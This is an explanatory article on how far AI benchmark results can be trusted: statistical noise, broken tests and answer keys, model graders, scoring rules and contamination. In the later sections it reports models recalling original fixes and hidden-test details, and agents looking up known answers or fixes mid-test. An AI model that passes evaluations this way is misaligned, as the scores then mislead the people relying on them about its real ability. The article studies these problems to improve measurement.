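A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, the setting that should make it choose the same words every time. Small rounding differences in the hardware and software can change a word, and everything after it may then change too. Qwen3-32B's scores at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in the same scaffold.

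In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model had to change a component of Django, a web framework. Its reasoning was the same in both runs for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then decided to "search for" the component in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, explored the code more widely and solved the task.

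Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because it can turn random variation in the answers, which averaging removes, into differences between items that remain after averaging.

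The three models averaged between 16% and 64%, well below today's leading models. The results should still be a fair guide to stronger models on this benchmark, because the standard error formula gives a limit on how much runs can vary. For example, at a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs can't be much more than 1.8 points. Longer tasks may be less predictable, because an early difference between runs has more time to grow.

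Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation, a tester needs about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point difference reliably and 36 to detect a one-point difference. These numbers account only for variation between runs, so after 36 runs of each agent, a tester would know fairly well which is better at these 500 tasks, but not whether it would also be better at another 500.

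### Comparing two models item by item

Two models tested on the same benchmark get the same easy and hard items, so much of the luck in the choice of items affects both scores equally. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models' scores on each item.

Suppose that model A solves 79% of 500 tasks and model B solves 77%. They both solve 355 tasks and both fail 75. A solves 40 that B misses, and B solves 30 that A misses. Only these last 70 tasks tell us anything about which model is better. If u is the number that only A solves and v is the number that only B solves, then

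standard error of the gap = √([(u + v)/n − ((u − v)/n)²] / n)
= √([0.14 − 0.0004] / 500) = 0.017

The gap is 2 points and its standard error is 1.7. The 95% range for A's lead runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points, so either model could be the better one. If the models were equally good, each of the 70 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would occur about 28% of the time.

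Someone who knows only the two totals has to treat the scores as independent, which makes the standard error of the gap √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points. This unpaired comparison is less precise and can miss a real difference. If A had won the 70 tasks by 45 to 25, its lead would be 4 points, which is 2.4 standard errors in a paired comparison but only about 1.5 in an unpaired one.

A paired comparison also makes repeated runs more useful. It removes much of the noise from the choice of items, so a larger share of the remaining noise comes from variation in the models' answers, which averaging over runs can reduce. Wang shows the combined effect of pairing and averaging for HumanEval, an older programming test with 164 problems.

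| Method | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one run | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

Miller gives a similar illustration for 198 questions. Running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest gap that a paired comparison can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The example contains a small arithmetic slip, and Miller's formula actually gives 12.9 and 6.8.)

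A paired comparison needs the result for every item, but many developers publish only totals. Wang compared many pairs of models on a range of benchmarks and found that when two models have similar scores, the paired standard error of the gap is usually close to the standard error of either score alone. For such models, a reader without item-level results can use the standard error of one score as an estimate. In the example above, the two standard errors are 1.7 and 1.8 points.

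This shortcut gives a rough check on the gaps between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On the 206 tasks of GDPx, Astra scored 19.3%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. Its 2.9-point lead over Fable is therefore about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Fable's three-point lead on the Intelligence Index is harder to attribute to chance. Six of the index's nine benchmarks have fewer than 140 tasks each, and together they carry 70% of the weight. If every benchmark were pass-or-fail and both models scored about 65% on each, the standard error of the gap would be roughly 1.5 points. This is only an approximation, because some benchmarks use ratings or partial credit. It puts Fable's lead at about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a real difference on the index at the settings tested.

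### Items that resemble one another

The standard error formula assumes that each item provides separate information. Many benchmarks break this assumption by including several questions about one passage or reusing a problem with different numbers. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong.

Miller measured the effect of grouping related questions with Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points. A version that treats the questions about each passage as a cluster gave 1.34 points, about three times as much. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

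The increase depends on how many items share a source and how similar the model's results on them are. With m items per source, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is 0 if results on items from the same source are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which generates school math problems from templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew one problem from each of 100 templates, a small math model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% ranges were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which by the formula makes the 100 problems from ten templates about as informative as 13 unrelated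 ones.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but clustering matters much less there, evidently because bugs in the same project have less in common than versions of the same math problem. Qiu found a standard deviation of 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 points for 40 tasks split evenly between two projects.

### Why the leader is often lucky

Even if every score is unbiased, the highest score on a leaderboard tends to be too high. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 77%, and each gets an independent chance error of about 1.5 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 79.3%. The leader is ahead only by chance, and its score will probably fall on a new test. This effect, called the winner's curse, also arises when a developer tests many variants of a model and publishes the best result.

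Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, using data on 173 entries, each a model in a particular scaffold. They drew 5,000 random samples of about 270 tasks and re-ranked the entries on each sample. They measured how far the winner's score on a sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the result to 500 tasks.

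They estimate that the top score of 79.2%, which two entries shared, was about 0.9 points too high. Each of the two came first in only about 30% of the samples, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. The researchers could not clearly separate the top 13 entries, but they found 15 tiers in the whole leaderboard, so a large difference in rank is still informative.

The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. A single increase that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one. But the progress over the year was real, because the median increase was 0.8 points, which means the 13 increases add up to at least 5.6 points.

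Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest excess on a test of only 50 tasks. To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before their correction and by 0.7 after it.

### How evaluators report chance, and what error bars leave out

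Leading evaluators now publish some information about uncertainty, but their error bars don't all mean the same thing. Epoch AI's bars extend one standard error either side of the score, so they contain the true score only about two thirds of the time. A 95% range would be almost twice as wide. For the ECI, it lists lower and upper confidence limits beside each score.

Artificial Analysis runs most of the smaller tests in its Intelligence Index three or five times and the large ones once. This is a sensible use of money because large tests have less noise. An exception is AA-Briefcase, which has 91 office tasks and carries 15% of the weight but is run only once. Artificial Analysis shows 95% ranges on its image and video leaderboards, which use human votes.

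Terminal-Bench's confidence ranges cover only the variation between runs. Wang considers this a mistake because it ignores luck in the choice of tasks. That luck makes a large difference on a benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks. The leaderboard's margins of about two points are reasonable for predicting the results of rerunning the same tasks, but far too narrow for judging general skill at working in a terminal.

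Even a correctly calculated range covers only chance variation. It doesn't account for errors in the answer key, a machine with too little memory, or answers that leaked into the training data. If the answer key is wrong on 10 of 198 questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score about 95% every time, and more runs will only make that figure look more certain. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a 95% range of 3.5 points either way, so if leaked answers added 8 points to that score, the true score would be well outside the range.

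## Wrong answer keys, faulty tests and unreliable graders

Even leading benchmarks contain many faulty tests and many errors in their answer keys. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a leading programming benchmark are broken, and Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in its own math benchmark. Such faults mostly lower every model's score, but they can also reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. Using a different grader or a different rule for counting wrong answers can also reverse it.

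### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | What happens to correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | The key says 12, but the right answer is 13 | It fails |
| Ambiguous item | The question asks for "the distance" between two towns, and the key assumes a straight line | It passes or fails depending on how the model reads the question |
| Test that rejects correct work | A hidden test calls a function by a name that the instructions never mention | It usually fails |
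| Test that accepts incorrect work | The instructions ask for three changes, and the hidden test checks only one | It passes, but so does a third of the work |

Wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and overly strict tests lower scores, while overly lenient tests raise them. Auditors often count items with any of these four faults as "broken", so a reader can't tell from the total alone whether the published scores are too low or too high.

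### Audits of two programming benchmarks

Programmers wrote the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified to check their own fix for each bug, so the tests can reject a different fix that works just as well. In the 2024 screening, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

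In 49 tasks, the tests accept only a particular implementation. One of these tasks is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the instructions don't specify. For example, one task is based on a fix for three problems in a math library. Its instructions describe only one of the problems, but its tests check all three. The remaining seven tasks have various other faults.

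The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that its model tended to fail, and unfair tasks are more common among those than in the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks it found mean that at least 16.4% of all 500 are flawed. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, since o3 would usually have passed them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%).

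OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

### Scores above the ceiling

If a share f of a benchmark's items rejects all correct work, a perfect model will score 1 − f. With f at 30%, that would be 70% on SWE-bench Pro. But OpenAI reports that the best models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks, and only about 512 are sound, so the model must have passed at least about 75 broken ones.

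Lenient tests explain part of the excess, because a task with lenient tests counts as broken but a model can still pass it. The agents judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Excluding those tasks leaves 170 broken tasks by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers', which puts the ceiling at 77% and 75% respectively. Lenient tests could therefore explain more than half of the excess, but not all of it.

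Strict tests also let some correct work through. OpenAI's description is that they invalidate "many functionally correct submissions", and a model that follows a project's naming habits may well choose the expected name. If g is the average chance that correct work passes a broken item, then

ceiling = 1 − f(1 − g)

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task needs to pass 34% of the broken ones to score 80.3%. A real model will fail some sound tasks as well. If it solved 95% of them, it would need to pass 46% of the broken ones to get the same score.

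The model may also have learned what the tests require during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called edit_only that the instructions did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of such memorization in SWE-bench Pro, so memorization probably explains less of the excess there.

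The reviewers may also have been too strict. Experienced reviewers disagree about when a hard task becomes an unfair one, as the two counts show. But a score of 80.3% would fit under the ceiling only if at least 56 of the 200 tasks in the lower count were actually fair.

These explanations can all be true at once, and someone with the results for each task could estimate how much each explanation contributes to the score. Until then, 80.3% is best read as a mixture of real skill, credit for incomplete fixes and success at anticipating hidden tests. A rise from 80% to 85% would be weak evidence of better programming, because many of the remaining failures may come from tasks whose tests reject correct work.

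### Errors in exam questions

Epoch AI has expert mathematicians review every FrontierMath problem. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a thorough human review, Epoch released a new version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

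The human reviewers probably missed so many errors because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. It is much quicker to read a solution and judge that it looks right. A strong model can solve the problem from scratch and compare its answer with the key.

Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. GPT-5.5's score then reportedly rose from 35% (about 17 of 48 private problems) to 73% (about 30 of 41), while the order of the models stayed similar. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 corrected problems before and solved them all afterwards, its total would have risen from about 17 to about 29. The correction can therefore explain nearly all of the rise, but only if the model solved practically every corrected problem. Chance or a change of settings may also have contributed.

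GPT-6 Astra later scored 98% on Tier 4, which suggests that few wrong answers remain in the key. A model that answers correctly can't score that high if the key is wrong on more than about one of the 43 problems.

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) excluded every question that the leading models of the day answered correctly. A model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the key is wrong, so this filter keeps questions with wrong keys. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter then leaves 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%, and human reviewers have to find them.

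FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) conflicted with published research. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then checked all 2,500 of the benchmark's questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and a final reviewer chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The paper lists the remaining 689 as uncertain.

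One of the wrong answers concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model would accept a word if the two models were identical. The answer in the key was less than 100%, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. In theory, identical models always agree, so the right answer is exactly 100%.

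These results do not mean that three quarters of the questions have wrong answers, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, and "uncertain" means the reviewers could not settle the matter. The reviewers also used models' answers as evidence, which could have biased some corrections towards the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested, but no Qwen model came near the top on either version.

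HLE-Diamond, a refined version of HLE from the same makers, has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index. A model's scores on the two versions are not comparable, because the questions changed along with the answer key. Artificial Analysis previously used 2,158 questions without images, while 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions include images.

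Older and easier tests have errors too. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark that covers dozens of academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the researchers could not resolve the other six.

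One question asked what happens when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both US net exports and GDP fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Unanimous disagreement with the key was nearly always justified, but it missed most wrong keys. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected 85 keys in the comparison, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original versions. If the method finds about 40% of all errors, the 63 wrong keys it found imply a total of about 160, or 3% of the questions. This estimate is rough because undiscovered errors may be harder to detect.

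Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a misconception. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a 1,500-question test of image understanding. On 134 questions, every readable answer was the same and differed from the key. The study treats these only as candidates for human review. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspicious GPQA Diamond questions. One probably had a wrong key, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice.

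Translation can introduce further errors. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), reviewers found major defects in 38 of 144 items from a translated version of MMLU. In 23 of them, the answer options no longer matched the originals.

### When errors change the order

Let s be a model's score on the sound items, h its score on the faulty ones and f the share of faulty items. The published gap between models A and B is

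(1 − f)(s_A − s_B) + f(h_A − h_B)

If both models fail every faulty item, the second term is zero, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. Model B can overtake a better model A only by scoring higher on the faulty items.

Suppose model A scores 90% on the sound items and model B scores 88%. If 5% of the items are faulty, B has to beat A by more than 38 points on the faulty items to come out ahead overall. If 30% are faulty, a lead of just under 5 points on them is enough. On SWE-bench Pro, B would get that lead by passing 11 more of the roughly 219 broken tasks than A. A model could easily do that by remembering more of the original fixes, or by happening to name functions the way the projects do.

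We can compare the two situations using the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives scores for four of the seven models whose results Zhai and colleagues list. "Repaired questions" are those where the reviewers changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
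| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

After the repairs, every model scored about 8 to 12 points higher on the full benchmark, and the ranking stayed the same. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, going from 4.6 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 3.6 points ahead. This only reduced Gemini's lead on the full benchmark from 7.1 points to 4.9, but it would have erased a two-point lead.

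A medical benchmark shows the same pattern. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer key for 612 questions without seeing any other model's responses. Most were questions that the leading models disagreed on or that all 12 tested models had missed. Claude rejected or questioned 125 of the key's answers. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two tied DeepSeek models by 0.3 points. No clinician had checked Claude's objections, so some may be mistaken.

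The evidence therefore supports trusting a large lead on a flawed benchmark, but not a small one. A benchmark can also be set up in a way that distorts some models' scores more than others'. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't process images only the text of the 272 HLE-Diamond questions with images, but still grades them on all 1,000 questions. This is fair if the aim is to measure everything a model can do, but a text-only model will have trouble scoring much above 73%, however well it reasons.

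### How models grade other models

Where exact matching is too rigid, evaluators often use a language model as the grader, because people are slow and expensive. The grader receives the question, the response, instructions, and usually either a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria a good response should meet). It returns a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Graders can also compare two responses to the same task and choose the better one.

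Even comparing a response with a reference answer involves judgement. Scale AI uses OpenAI's o3-mini to grade Humanity's Last Exam, and warns that another grader or prompt could change the result in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number must be. Artificial Analysis uses the official grading prompt for HLE-Diamond with a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Changing what counts as an answer can affect some models' scores and not others'. *The Metanym Game* (2026) rescored 12 models' existing responses to GPQA Diamond with a stricter rule that accepted only an explicit final answer. Three models lost 1.5 to 3.5 points, and the other nine lost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 77.3%.

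Rubrics give the grader more chances to make a mistake. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. In the main score, a response passes only if it meets every criterion. Grader errors therefore limit the score a model can expect, even if every criterion is sound. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect response to a task with 13 criteria passes about 88% of the time (0.99¹³). If it wrongly rejects 3%, the response passes about 67% of the time.

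In two studies, model graders agreed with people in most cases. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined how agents respond to false accusations. Its model grader gave the same rating as experts in 85% to 88% of 60 cases, depending on the measure, while the experts agreed with one another in 90% to 92%. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 label 2,203 claims about three cities. The model's labels matched those of one human annotator 85% of the time. When they differed, Fable's label was the harsher one 65% of the time.

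Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If 80% of responses are correct, a grader that marks everything correct will agree with an expert 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, a model grader agreed with human raters on 80.3% of answers across six languages, for a kappa of 0.60. Agreement was higher when the question and answer were in the same language.

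Graders agree much less on why an answer is wrong than on whether it is wrong. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), model and human graders sorted wrong answers into categories of failure, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.09 to 0.18. The model grader used one category 1.81 times as often as people did. Removing faulty items, including two corrupted translations, lowered the ratio to 1.17, so most of the grader's apparent bias came from those items.

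A model can reach the right answer by an invalid shortcut, so checking it against a reference answer doesn't rule out bad reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines this problem on science benchmarks, using other models to audit the solutions. Experts who reviewed a sample checked whether the model had carried out the important steps, but found that the auditors tended to judge whether the solution looked like a proper derivation. They also found that about 3% of the sampled benchmark items were defective.

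A model used as a grader may also favour responses from its own family. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) checked three graders for this bias and found no meaningful effect. The graders agreed with one another on 93% to 96% of short answers in English. But short factual answers leave little room for favouritism, so the finding on bias may not extend to essays or business reports.

For such work, Artificial Analysis uses panels of graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of office tasks, each criterion is always judged by the same grader, acting alone. This spreads any favouritism across companies, but it can still affect individual decisions, where a majority vote might remove it. On four other benchmarks, which make up 45% of the Intelligence Index, an OpenAI model is the only model grader. Any bias towards OpenAI's models there would have helped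 GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it can't explain why Claude Fable 5.2 came out ahead.

A grader's mistakes change the ranking of models only if its error rates differ between them. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 78%, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers from both. If it also rejects 5% of correct answers from both, their scores are 77.0% and 75.2%, so A still leads. If it rejects only 2% of B's correct answers, perhaps because B states its answers more clearly, B scores 77.5% and takes the lead. The grader would still agree with experts on at least 95% of each model's answers, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

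Better grading seems to change models' scores more than their rankings. When Artificial Analysis (2026) improved the grading of several benchmarks in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

Even with a perfect answer key and grader, the ranking of models can depend on how the benchmark counts wrong answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and outputs "I don't know" for the other 30.

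| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 55 | A |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 40 | B |

More generally, if a model loses c points for each wrong answer, A scores 60 − 40c and B scores 55 − 15c. The scores are equal when c is 0.2, so B scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a fifth of the credit for a right one.

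A rule that counts only right answers also rewards guessing. If B guessed on its 30 remaining questions and got a quarter of them right, its score would rise to 62.5, beating A. Its user would get 7.5 more right answers and 22.5 more wrong ones. When each wrong answer loses a full point, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

AA-Omniscience, a 3,000-question test of factual knowledge, uses this kind of penalty in its main score, subtracting points for wrong answers and treating abstentions as neutral. The Intelligence Index instead includes the test as two components, accuracy (weighted 10%) and avoiding false answers (5%). In the example above, A's lead in accuracy would be worth 0.5 index points and B's lead on the other component at least 1.25, so B would score higher on the two combined.

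Rules for partial credit can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose each task has 13 criteria. One model meets all of them on 60% of tasks and half of them on average on the rest, and another meets 12 on every task. If a response must meet every criterion to pass, the models score 60% and 0%. If each criterion earns equal credit, they score 80% and 92%. The all-or-nothing score is more useful to someone who needs finished work that nobody will check, while an editor who can easily add one missing point would do better with the second model.

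## Answers the model has already seen or can look up

A perfect answer key and grader can show that an answer is right, but not how the model got it. The model may have memorized the answer in training or found it online during the test. In 2026 the company Cursor found that a leading model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the programming tasks it passed, although it could probably have solved most of them without it.

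### Three kinds of advance knowledge

People use the word "contamination" for three different things.

| What happened | Example | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| The items or their answers were in the training data | A model recites the original fix for a SWE-bench bug | Yes |
| The model found the answer during the test | An agent opens a web page that contains the exam question and its answer | Yes |
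| The developer trained the model on similar tasks | A model practises on thousands of other multiple-choice questions | No |

Training on similar tasks is the hard case because it is difficult to separate from ordinary training. Developers who want a model to work well in a terminal train it on terminal tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 such tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for exact copies, near copies and tasks with the same meaning. Even if a model trained this way has never seen a test item, it has practised the kind of work the test contains.

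Developers can also target a benchmark more directly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and kept the closest tenth of the text. A model trained without this selection could score lower even if it were just as capable in general.

### How much a leak adds to a score

The number of leaked items doesn't tell us how inflated a score is, because a model gains nothing from an answer it could have worked out. Let e be the share of items whose answers the model has, r its success rate on those items, and s what its success rate on them would have been without the answers. Then

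inflation = e(r − s)

Suppose the answers to 100 of 500 questions leak to two models, and both get 95% of those questions right. Without the leak, model A would have scored 90% on every part of the test and model B 70%. The leak adds 1 point to A's score and 5 points to B's, so A's lead shrinks from 20 points to 16. A leak that reaches every model therefore tends to hide differences between them.

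The effect of a leak also varies between benchmarks. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) examined six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that between 1% and 47% of the items overlapped with online text, depending on the benchmark. Models generally did much better on the overlapping items in ARC and HellaSwag, but overlap made little difference on MMLU.

### Memorized answers

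One way to detect memorization is to ask a model for details it could hardly produce without having seen the item. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which also found the faulty tests, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, original fix and tests, and let it try different approaches over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each response revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning.

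All three models reproduced original fixes or details of the task descriptions for some tasks. Given only an identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude named the file and function that one fix changed and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the description. The fragment said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which nearly gives the fix away. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which was in the original fix but not in the fragment.

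These examples are convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so we can't calculate how much the scores were inflated. The method can also miss exposure, because a model might remember enough to choose the function name that a hidden test requires without being able to recite the fix. With the same method on SWE-bench Pro, no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

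Anthropic also screens for memorization. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes its statement that the screens flagged some SWE-bench problems, but that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when those problems were excluded. Anthropic did not identify the flagged problems or give the score without them, so the statement supports the order of the two models but leaves uncertain how high either would score without those problems.

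A developer can also search its training data for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders can't do this for most models because they don't have the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public figures on overlap, and argue that developers should publish them.

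Even with access to the training data, a text search misses reworded test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for reworded versions of test items, meaning training examples that teach a model everything it needs to solve the item. At least 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces had one, as did every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded versions.

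The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the items in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, in one of Olmo's training sets. Olmo's developers had filtered their data and reported scores on this benchmark. They have since fixed the error.

To measure the effect of twins, the researchers trained models on a mixture with about 4 twins per 10,000 examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, rose by 10 to 11 points on items that had no twins in the training data. A few twins can therefore raise scores substantially, but real MuSR scores may not be inflated by that much, because the search had found no natural twins of MuSR items.

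### New questions as a check

Someone without access to a model's training data can compare its scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in that data. The model can't have memorized items created after the cutoff.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 older items and 70% on 100 newer ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.054

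The gap is 10 points with a standard error of 5.4, so it could be chance. The newer items might also be harder. A small gap wouldn't prove that the older score is free of contamination, because the training data may contain near-duplicates of the newer items.

Writing a new version of the whole test to match the original helps control for differences in difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a public set of school math problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, human solvers completed an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones,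 so the new test was not noticeably harder.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop. It seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for just one model, so the researchers suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test. For such a model, r − s is close to zero.

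A twin test can also miss training on test items. If that training makes a model better at other items of the same kind too, as in the MuSR experiment, its scores on the old and new versions will rise together.

### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with web access can look up a benchmark's answers even if it hasn't memorized them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba that searches the web and writes up what it finds. They ran it on six medical benchmarks and checked every page it opened. They distinguished search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both the question and the answer.

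Only pages that contained the answer consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it found such a page for about a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found the page and 79% just after. But the researchers estimate that leaks inflated scores by at most 4% on any of the benchmarks, since the agent could often have answered correctly without them.

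Google's Gemini Deep Research is an even clearer example. It opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical exam. Yet it scored 97% with web search off and 99% with it on, so the leaks could hardly have added more than two points.

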